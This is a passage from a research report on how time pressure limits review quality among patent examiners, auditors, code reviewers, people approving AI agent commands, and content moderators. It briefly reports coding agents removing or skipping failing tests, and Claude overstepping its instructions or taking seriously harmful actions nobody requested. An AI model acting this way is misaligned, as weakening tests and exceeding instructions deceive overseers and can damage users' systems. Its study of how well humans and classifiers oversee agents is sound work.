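Examiners also face a large backlog, which fell from 837,928 unexamined applications in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026, according to IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) describes performance rules for fiscal year 2026 under which a GS-14 examiner must still produce nearly twice as much per hour as a GS-7 examiner. The rules also raise the output needed for a "fully successful" rating from 95% of the target to 100%. But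 supervisors must now review every first decision by examiners with signing authority, which restores some of the checking that used to end with promotion.

### Hurried auditors

A hurried auditor can leave a gap that is much harder to detect than a patent examiner's mistake, because anyone can search the prior art again later. Financial auditors check a company's accounts through a list of tests, such as asking a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, and sign off each test as they finish it. *Premature sign-off* means signing for a test without completing it. Investors can't detect this from the audit report, which may describe key audit matters (the areas that demanded the most judgement) but doesn't normally say how long anyone spent on them.

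Auditors face two kinds of time pressure. *Time budget pressure* arises when a firm allots fewer hours than the work needs, often because it has agreed to a low fee. *Deadline pressure* arises when the work must be finished by a certain date, however many hours the team can charge. Extra staff can help meet a deadline, but they use up the budget faster.

Surveys suggest that premature sign-off is common. In a 1978 study for a US commission on auditors' responsibilities, John Rhode found that more than half of the auditors who replied admitted to it. A 2019 survey by Julie Persellin and colleagues found that auditors worked about five hours a week beyond the point where they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the busiest time of year. These self-reports show that auditors cut corners and worry about their workload, but they don't measure how many errors in company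 accounts auditors miss as a result.

In *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff tested whether hurried auditors cut corners regardless of the risk that the accounts are wrong. Each auditor considered a case with high or low time budget pressure and a high or low risk of such errors, and two possible shortcuts, accepting doubtful evidence and testing only part of a chosen sample. Under time pressure, a higher risk made auditors less likely to take only one of these shortcuts.

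That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that auditors under pressure save some effort for cases where a mistake is more likely. It also means that the quality of a rushed audit depends on judging the risk correctly at the start. The experiment measured how inclined auditors were to take shortcuts in a hypothetical case, and they may act differently with a real client and budget.

Linda McDaniel's 1990 experiment directly measured how well staff auditors performed audit tasks under different degrees of time pressure. As the pressure rose, they became more efficient but their work got worse, so a manager who tracked only their hours would have seen an improvement.

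Researchers can infer the quality of real audits from company accounts, though only indirectly. Many US companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors are busiest in the same few weeks. In 2012 Dennis López and Gary Peters found signs of lower audit quality where this *workload compression* was greater. Companies' profits included larger accounting adjustments that standard models could not explain, and were more likely to meet or narrowly beat a target.

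Tamara Lambert and colleagues reported a similar result in 2017, after US regulators shortened the deadline for larger companies' annual reports from 90 days to 75, and then to 60 for the largest. They concluded that the added time pressure reduced the quality of reported earnings. But a shorter deadline also hurries the company's own accountants, so auditors may not be responsible for the whole decline.

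Inspection results are weaker evidence of how time affects audits. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It selects many audits because they look risky, and the rates combine rushed audits with the rest.

Time pressure doesn't always make auditors' judgement worse. In an experiment published in 1997, Steven Glover gave auditors relevant evidence about the risk of a misstatement, along with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened their response to the relevant evidence, as they do with most people, but less so when the auditors were short of time. Some pressure may therefore help reviewers ignore padding, if they can already tell what is important. But it can't help them finish a test that needs more hours than they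 have. Outside auditors of AI developers will have the same problem if they must report before a fixed release date.

### Is more time worth the cost?

Even if extra hours improve review, they may cost more than they are worth. Lemley argued in 2001 that the Patent Office was right to examine applications quickly. At most about 2% of patents lead to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. He called the office "rationally ignorant" because thoroughly investigating hundreds of thousands of patents that nobody will use against anyone would be wasteful. Courts can spend far more hours on each of the few that matter.

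In a rough calculation, Lemley found that doubling examination time from 18 hours to 36 would cost more than it saved. It would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of obtaining patents, including applicants' legal bills. He guessed that the extra hours would prevent 10% of patents, which would save 10% of the $2.62 billion spent on lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. His much more generous guess was that they would eliminate 46% of disputes, the share of fully litigated patents that courts found invalid. Even that would save only $1.21 billion.

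Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced some of these guesses with estimates from their promotion data and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer (assumed) | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower (assumed) | 44% lower |
| Annual cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
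| Annual savings | $262 million | $904 million |

The larger effect on litigation would not have changed Lemley's mind by itself, since a 46% reduction also failed his test. The two sides differ most on applicants' legal bills. Lemley expected more thorough examiners to raise more objections, which lawyers would charge to answer. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time settled applications in fewer rounds of correspondence, and counted a saving of $301 million. Without it, their total savings would be $603 million, slightly less than the $660 million in extra staff costs. But they left out the harm that invalid patents do to competitors and consumers, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for more time.

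Their estimate also extrapolates beyond the evidence. Promotions show what happens when an examiner in artificial intelligence has 23 hours instead of 45, but not what a junior examiner would do with 90. Doubling everyone's time without lengthening the queue would take about 7.7 million more hours a year. If examiners spent the same share of their working time on examination as in 2025, the office would need about 4,800 more full-time examiners. It employed 8,944 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. That many recruits might not be as good as the present staff.

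Patent attorney Gene Quinn, the founder of IPWatchdog, raised another objection in the site's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). He argued that nobody should expect perfect examination for $10,000 to $20,000 when challengers often spend more than $1 million attacking a single patent. That is a good argument against aiming for perfection, but it doesn't show whether a few more hours of examination would save more than they cost.

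When Frakes and Wasserman (2018) summarised their case on the blog Patently-O, an anonymous commenter with litigation experience replied that examiners lacked skill, not time, saying that the commenter's own team could usually find better prior art in about ten minutes. Skill surely matters, but it doesn't explain why the same examiners' decisions worsened just after a promotion and improved when everyone received two more hours.

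In the drug study, Frakes and Wasserman made a narrower calculation that depends less on legal bills. Giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save an estimated $32.2 million in litigation, with a range of $4.3 million to $46.5 million. Cheaper generic drugs would reach the market an average of 52 days sooner, which would be worth about $3.9 billion to consumers in present value. Frakes and Wasserman caution that lower expected profits could discourage companies from developing new drugs, and that this loss might outweigh the gains.

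In the same study, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that litigation would have achieved 68% of the earlier patent expiry anyway, which gives a rough idea of how well courts make up for hasty examination. Lemley's argument works best where a later check like this can correct mistakes in time. A quick look at an AI-drafted memo may be enough if a colleague will review it before anyone relies on it. But when an AI agent asks permission to delete a company's only copy of its records, the overseer has to take the time to check before approving the request.

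## How much code can a reviewer check well?

Programmers usually check each other's code before it goes into use, and their review tools record the size of each change and when people comment on it. The evidence suggests that a person can review a few hundred lines an hour, and still misses many flaws at that pace. AI agents write code much faster than that, so some reviewers now rely on plans, summaries and test results instead of the code.

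In a *code review*, one or more programmers read a proposed change before it joins the shared program. On GitHub, a website where many teams store their code, the author proposes the change in a *pull request*, a page that shows the lines to add and delete. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises them, and someone with authority accepts or rejects the change. A pull request normally waits until somebody approves it, whereas a patent examiner who finds no fault must grant the patent. Requiring approval protects the program only if the person approving has read the code.

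### Lines per hour

The best-known limits come from a study at Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. SmartBear supplied the review software and analysed the records of 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear recommended a limit of 200 lines, an absolute maximum of 400, and a top speed of 400 to 500 lines an hour. It combined the size and speed limits, and cited other research, to argue that nobody should review for much more than an hour at a time.

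SmartBear had a product to sell, and its founder described the project to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, as a study of review "using our tool". The measurements also have problems. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post about the full study, Conley explains that developers' defect logs were too unreliable to use. SmartBear instead read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of these reviews. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study can't show what share of them reviewers caught.

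Conley notes that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate, around 15 an hour, whatever the size of the change. At that rate, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone reading 600 finds 25. The slower reader checks each line more thoroughly but finds no more defects per hour. The Cisco figures therefore support reviewing important code more slowly, but they don't show that a reviewer with a fixed number of hours finds more defects in total by slowing down.

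Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, had better data on what reviewers missed. They studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written using the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record their time and the defects they find at each stage. The records therefore included defects that survived a review and turned up in testing. Kemerer and Paulk found that faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects, even after they accounted for differences in programmers' ability. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews.

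These programmers were checking their own work, and people generally learn the method through small course exercises. Reviewers of someone else's code in a large system may need more time. The detection rates are somewhat too high because they leave out defects that nobody found. At the recommended pace, a 1,000-line change would take five hours to review, and a careful review still missed a large share of the known defects.

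Defect counts also don't measure how serious the defects are. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three-quarters did not affect the software's visible behaviour. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change, but a reviewer could find many such defects and still miss one that lets an attacker in. If the same proportion held at Cisco, fewer than four of the 15 defects found in an hour would have affected the program's visible behaviour.

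### Reviewers who know the file

A reviewer's contribution also depends on whether they have seen the code before. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews at Microsoft. Seven developers rated comments they had received on their code. The researchers then labelled several hundred more comments themselves and trained a program to classify the rest as useful or not.

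When reviewers had never reviewed a file before, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% when they had. The share rose until about the fifth review of the file, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. Having edited the file before made less difference. It raised the share from 60% to 71% for the search engine Bing, but only from 62% to 63% for the email server Exchange.

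Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers ask questions or raise false alarms because they don't know the constraints behind a design. Their questions may help them learn the system, but the developers who wrote the code did not usually count these as useful. The proportion of useful comments also fell as the number of files in a change rose, perhaps because reviewers skimmed.

The share of comments that are useful doesn't show how many flaws a reviewer caught. The program judged usefulness mainly by whether the author had changed the code within a line of the comment, so a suggestion to rename a variable could count as much as the discovery of a serious bug. A reviewer who made two good suggestions and overlooked a security hole would score 100%. The program also misclassified about one comment in six, but this would distort the comparison only if it made more mistakes with one group of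 reviewers than the other.

A later study of open-source software, Turzo and Bosu's *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023), instead found no significant link between a reviewer's history with a file and the usefulness of their comments, though reviewers with more coding experience wrote more useful ones. Turzo and Bosu sorted 2,500 comments by hand and used a survey of 160 developers to score how useful each kind was. Their sample is far smaller than Microsoft's, but it should still have shown an effect as large as a doubling unless very few comments came from reviewers new to the file. Familiarity may matter more in some organisations than in others, or it may matter less when the measure separates serious findings from trivial ones.

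### When AI joins the review

Many teams now have AI read a change before or alongside a human reviewer. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods. The first ended when a generative AI tool first reviewed a change. In the second, large language models commented on the code. The third began with the first review by an agent, which could also look up other parts of the project and run tools. The study concerns who reviewed the code, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

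The projects fell into three groups by how quickly they adopted AI reviewers. The table compares the period before AI with the period of agents.

| Adoption of AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines | Pull requests with at least one warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8.5 → 6.0 | 83.8% → 85.8% (not significant) |
| Rapid, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 → 5.3 (not significant) | 83.6% → 88.0% |
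| Rapid, starting with agents | 32% | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81.0% → 83.5% (not significant) |

Reviews sped up in two of the groups. The speed figures are harder to interpret because they divide waiting time by the size of the change, so a 400-line change that waits two days looks twice as fast as a 200-line change that waits just as long. But the share of pull requests that waited more than two days also fell, and the share of very large changes stayed flat, so the gain is probably real. The gain is in elapsed time, which includes nights, weekends and time in the queue, and GitHub's records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

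Quality is harder to judge, because Zhong and colleagues counted warning signs in the review process rather than missed bugs. They tracked six of these "review smells", such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. The last of these accounts for most of the increase in smells when AI is involved. It appeared in 16% of reviews by humans alone, 60% of those involving language models and 53% of those involving agents. A team that uses one AI tool to review every change will trigger this warning even if its reviews don't get worse.

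If the same AI reviewer checks every change, its blind spots apply to all of them, and Ghanem's covariance term grows if the model that wrote the code shares those blind spots. But the study gives no direct evidence on whether AI reviewers let more or fewer flaws through.

It does show that in the two groups that sped up, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were faster than human-only reviews. In 75% to 95% of these pull requests, the agents posted a summary of the change and a human answered with a single short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. When the older language models joined a discussion that a human had begun, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI, and took longer to decide.

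A short reply could mean that the summary saved the reviewer unnecessary work, or that the reviewer read only the summary. The same question came up in the Cisco study 20 years ago. In about 15% of its reviews, authors had added notes explaining their changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, since reviewers still argued with them and looked elsewhere in the code. Conley suspected that the notes had steered reviewers away from the problems, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in annotated lines, a figure SmartBear did not publish. A team could find out which is true of agents' summaries by comparing how many seeded errors people catch with and without the summary.

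### Reading code that an agent wrote

Agents also increase the amount of code waiting for review. In 2025 Hao Li and colleagues collected more than 450,000 pull requests by five coding agents, and found one developer who had submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. Maintainers accepted agents' changes less often than people's, although the agents' code was structurally simpler. The same year, Miku Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 84% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that just over half of the accepted ones were merged without further changes. The high acceptance rate may reflect good code or quick reading.

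GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code contained more redundancy than people's but that reviewers felt better about approving it. GitHub sells an AI reviewer and advises readers to run it first, so its guide is best treated as a source of practical warnings. The guide warns that an agent whose code fails the automatic tests may remove or skip the tests, and that code can pass every test and still be wrong, for example by omitting a permission check that no test covers.

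GitHub's suggested routine for reviewing an agent's pull request takes ten minutes, which is enough to read 67 lines at 400 lines an hour. The reviewer looks first for weakened tests and duplicated functions, then follows one important path through the code from start to finish. That may be a sensible use of ten minutes, but it leaves most of a large change unread. GitHub also says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. If each session produced only 200 lines, a colleague reading at Kemerer and Paulk's recommended pace would need 12 hours to review them all. Bosu and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week on reviews, including preparing their own code for review.

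*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who looked at its action log or written reasoning usually skimmed. The interviewees put more effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand and checking the result afterwards.

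How closely they checked the result depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Between these extremes, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did;
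- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- glancing over summaries, function names or diagrams for signs of trouble;
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

Each shortcut replaces a long document with a shorter one, and fails when the shorter one doesn't accurately reflect the longer one. An agent may depart from its plan, for example. Tests are a good substitute for reading only if they cover what matters and the agent hasn't weakened them, as several of the developers said. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

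Reviewers sometimes take the last shortcut because they lack expertise rather than time. A developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier used an agent to build a feature in it. The developer reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. More time would have done little to improve that review.

The developers also lacked information that would have made checking easier. Some didn't know which model they were using, how it reached its decisions, or what happened to customer data they sent it. An agent's own explanations didn't reliably supply this information. One developer estimated that they were wrong about 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when they were wrong. After asking for a correction, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. With three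 rounds of corrections, someone reviewing a 300-line change could have to read 1,200 lines, counting the first review.

Several participants said that code they hadn't written was slower to read and harder to understand. That is a reason to doubt that the older speed limits apply here, because Kemerer and Paulk's programmers already knew the code they were checking. Developers who hand most of the writing to agents may lose the familiarity that helped Microsoft's reviewers. The interviews can't show how many errors any of these habits let through. The participants also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and longer ones would leave them with more to read at the end.

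### Approving an agent's commands

Some reviews last only a second or two. Claude Code originally asked for permission each time before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about commands.

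A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, because a developer who catches every dangerous command can have the same rate as one who catches none. Suppose two developers are each asked to approve 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. The first refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless commands that would have wasted time. The second refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all ten dangerous ones.

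Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But the rejection rates for plans and commands would differ even if users read both with equal care. People often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

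Planting errors is a more direct way to measure how well reviewers catch them. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others in ways that affected detection.

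The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting a real database would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, but even 30% is far better than the testers' miss rate.

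Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every request carefully. The experiment suggests that few people keep that up for long, so a request that needs a human decision should not arrive after 50 routine ones.

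## What can a content moderator judge in seconds?

Like a developer approving an agent's commands, a content moderator makes one narrow decision after another, but for a whole shift. The moderator decides whether each social media post breaks the platform's rules, often in less than 30 seconds. In that time, a trained moderator can usually apply a clear rule to a post with a plain meaning. Posts whose meaning depends on slang, local politics or the rest of a conversation are much harder to judge, and very few of them reach a specialist with more time.

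### From flag to appeal

Moderation usually starts when an automated system or a user flags a post. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) explains that platforms immediately remove posts that their systems flag with high confidence and send other suspected violations to trained reviewers. These posts join a queue, where the platform may put the most harmful kinds first. A moderator compares each post with the rulebook, then leaves it up, removes it or covers it with a warning screen.

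When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends one image from a multi-image post for review, the moderator may have to decide without seeing the others. In March 2026, Meta was still in the early stages of considering changing this.

Moderators can pass some difficult posts to specialists, and users can appeal many decisions. In the EU, users can also take a dispute to an independent body.

Meta's moderators could not make all of its enforcement decisions themselves. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, reports in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024) puts the number of Meta's moderators at about 15,000. If they shared the work equally, each would make more than 6,600 decisions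 a day, with about four seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The Board points out that even with 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day.

### Seconds per decision

Most figures for moderators' workloads come from the workers themselves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed TikTok moderators in Colombia, and the campaign group Fight the New Drug relays Business Insider's interviews with others in Morocco. The University of Queensland (2025) describes doctoral student Tania Chatterjee's study of moderators in India. In the newest account, *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 TikTok workers in London, with a trade union's support, before the company's layoffs of August 2025.

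| Moderators | Source | Workload | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Colombia (one worker) | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 900 videos a day | About 15 |
| TikTok, Morocco (one worker) | Fight the New Drug | 200 videos an hour, later 360 | 18, later 10 |
| Several moderators, India | University of Queensland | About 1,500 items in eight hours | 15 to 20 |
| TikTok, London | Gebrekidan | 1,000 videos a day, later 172 an hour | 21 at the later rate |

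These figures are approximate. The Colombian moderator had seven working hours for 900 videos, or 28 seconds each, so the 15-second viewing time probably excludes other parts of the job.

The London moderators had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed. At 172 videos an hour, they had about 21 seconds for each, so the average video could last no more than 42 seconds, even if they spent no time on the decision. They had a minute to consult the guidelines when choosing which rule to apply, but using the full minute took the time for almost three videos.

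Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who took 18 seconds a post on average. When they saw only the post, the fastest averaged about 7 seconds and the slowest 45, so if an employer set them all the same quota, some would have far more time to think than others.

### What an accuracy score measures

Employers also set accuracy targets. The TikTok moderators in London had to score above 90%, and anyone who fell short at least three times in a row could lose their job. In Morocco the target was 95%, and the score measured how closely a moderator's labels matched those of senior colleagues who had watched the same videos. A moderator can therefore lose marks for noticing something the senior colleagues missed.

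A moderator can also have a high accuracy score while missing most violations. The London workers estimated that about 3% of their videos could be graphic. If 3% of the videos in a queue broke the rules, a moderator who approved every one would be 97% accurate and catch no violations. Employers need to know both the share of harmful posts a moderator misses and the share of harmless posts the moderator removes.

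### Explanations that save a second

Calabrese and colleagues tested whether explanations help at this speed. Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In one, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a "generic" explanation, the text of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a "structured" explanation, which highlighted the relevant words and labelled them, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

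Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, while generic explanations made no detectable difference to speed. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, a moderator with structured explanations could judge about 127 more posts, or judge the same number and have 35 minutes left for difficult ones. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations and three became slower. All three had started with them, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

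Moderators' survey answers suggest why the format mattered. Most looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, probably because they already knew the rules, whereas 60% consistently used the structured ones. The highlighting directed them to the words they needed to judge, although some said they still had to read the whole post for context.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation. This result is hard to interpret because 90% of the posts broke the rules. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%, while moderators who saw posts without explanations scored between 73% and 92%. But Calabrese and colleagues also found no significant change on the harmless posts alone, or on hateful posts with wrong explanations. Crowdworkers created the answer key, so the professionals may have been right in some of the cases recorded as errors.

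The time saving also depends on good explanations. The best published model for producing structured explanations was too unreliable, so the researchers used explanations written by people and deliberately made some of them wrong. All the moderators were experienced, and the study covered only hate speech in English. New staff might gain more from seeing the rule. Highlighting words would not help much with a video.

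### Missing context, unfamiliar language and fatigue

The Snapchat moderators said that in their regular work they were most often unsure because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and a lack of cultural context. A moderator can't learn what a word means from seeing it highlighted. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for complex posts, which they think might improve accuracy but not speed.

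Other experiments suggest that a small amount of context can change a decision. In 2020 John Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked people to judge comments from Wikipedia discussions with and without the preceding comment. In one experiment, about 5% of the comments got the opposite label when people could not see the context. At that rate, missing context would affect 75 decisions a shift for a moderator who reviews 1,500 items. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the dialect, which a moderator could learn from a one-line note in very little time.

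Platforms can also supply this knowledge by choosing moderators who already have it, but they don't always do so. One of the London workers told Gebrekidan that Portuguese-speaking colleagues had moderated other languages with translation tools until TikTok hired native speakers. The Oversight Board reports that Meta also used non-native speakers for some languages, with software that translated posts and highlighted slurs. Such software can help moderators recognize known insults, but a new coded phrase may look harmless in translation.

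Long shifts add another problem. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a dial for rare double jumps of its pointer, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Moderators have a more varied task, but they also spend hours looking for uncommon violations. One London worker described automatically comparing each disturbing post with a worse one. A moderator who does this may gradually become more lenient, though the interviews didn't measure this.

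Breaks might help, but another worker said that even going to the bathroom lowered a moderator's score for time spent working. Wellness sessions did not count as work either, so moderators felt they couldn't spare the time to attend.

### What appeals reveal about errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, or twice for the largest. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. They list the number of moderators for each language, the accuracy of automated systems and the outcomes of appeals.

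Staffing by language can be very uneven. In its first DSA report, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one each for Dutch and Polish. Working out how long each moderator has per post would also require the number of posts that people review in each language.

Many appeals succeed. In *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, Pingen (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Act, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. According to Euronews (2026), the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them.

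Neither percentage is an error rate, because people contest only some decisions and are more likely to contest those they think are wrong. Suppose two platforms each make 1,000 decisions and appeals always reach the right answer.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that users contest | 20 | 100 |
| Correct decisions that users contest | 20 | 300 |
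| Reversal rate | 50% | 25% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes but has half the reversal rate, perhaps because appealing is so easy there that many people do it without good grounds. Publishing only reversal rates would make Platform B look like the more accurate platform.

Appeals can also go wrong, and some reversals happen without anyone reviewing the post again. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the Centre's first report put overturned decisions at more than three-quarters, a figure that included cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. To estimate the error rate, a platform would have to give careful reviewers enough time and context to rejudge a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody contested.

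### When specialists run short

Some posts need more judgement than ordinary moderators are allowed to use. At Meta, only specialist teams can decide, for example, that a post breaks the rules but should stay up because it is newsworthy. Meta told the Board that it hadn't let larger groups of reviewers make these decisions because quality and consistency suffered. This makes the specialists a bottleneck. In 2022, only about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified as breaking its rules reached them through *cross-check*, a programme of extra review meant to prevent mistaken removals.

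Cross-check had two routes, and Meta had too few reviewers for both of them.

| | Accounts on a list | Posts chosen by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefited | Politicians, media organisations, business partners and others | Potentially any user |
| Was extra review guaranteed? | Yes | No |
| What happened if no reviewer was free? | The post stayed up | Meta applied the original penalty after two to four days |
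| Share of reviewed posts that turned out to be allowed | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

The shortage of reviewers caused opposite mistakes on the two routes. Harmful posts from listed accounts stayed up while they attracted most of their views. Decisions on these accounts took more than five days on average, but about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. In another case, a famous footballer posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. People viewed the images 56 million times, and Meta blamed a backlog for its delay in removing them.

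On the algorithmic route, Meta probably removed many harmless posts because nobody had time to review them. The unreviewed posts may have included fewer mistakes than the reviewed ones, since Meta prioritised posts for review partly by how likely a mistake was. But 70% to 80% of reviewed posts turned out to be allowed, so the number of wrongful removals was probably still large.

Meta wanted this share to be high, since a high share would mean that cross-check was sending the right posts for another look. The Board objected that Meta could not show whether the final decisions were correct. It also found that the regional reviewers knew the language and local context, but a team that relied on their translations usually made the final decision for listed accounts.

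Meta later cleared the backlog for listed accounts. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says that resolution time fell by 96% for 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, compared with the previous six months. The figure leaves out the other 10% of cases, which could include the longest waits.

Specialists' time remained scarce as the programme grew. In late 2024 Meta moved regional teams to the final stage of review, which left them without the capacity to look regularly for more accounts that needed protection. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta invested in another system to reduce mistaken removals on a large scale in 2025, but its most specialised reviewers still handled highly sensitive posts about subjects such as activism and journalism.

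### The cases that AI leaves to people

Automated systems were already doing much of the moderation before the latest changes. TikTok told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that they removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the cuts were still under way in November 2026. AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the work for certain formats by the end of the year.

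If AI takes the easy posts, the posts left for people are harder on average, and a quota set for the old mix becomes unrealistic. Suppose 80% of posts take 10 seconds to judge and the other 20% take a minute. A moderator can then judge 180 an hour. Once AI handles all the easy ones, the same moderator can judge only 60 an hour.

The London moderators' work had already become harder because TikTok stopped sending the most graphic videos first to moderators in countries such as Kenya, so the London staff saw more of them. They told Gebrekidan that neither their pay nor their support improved.

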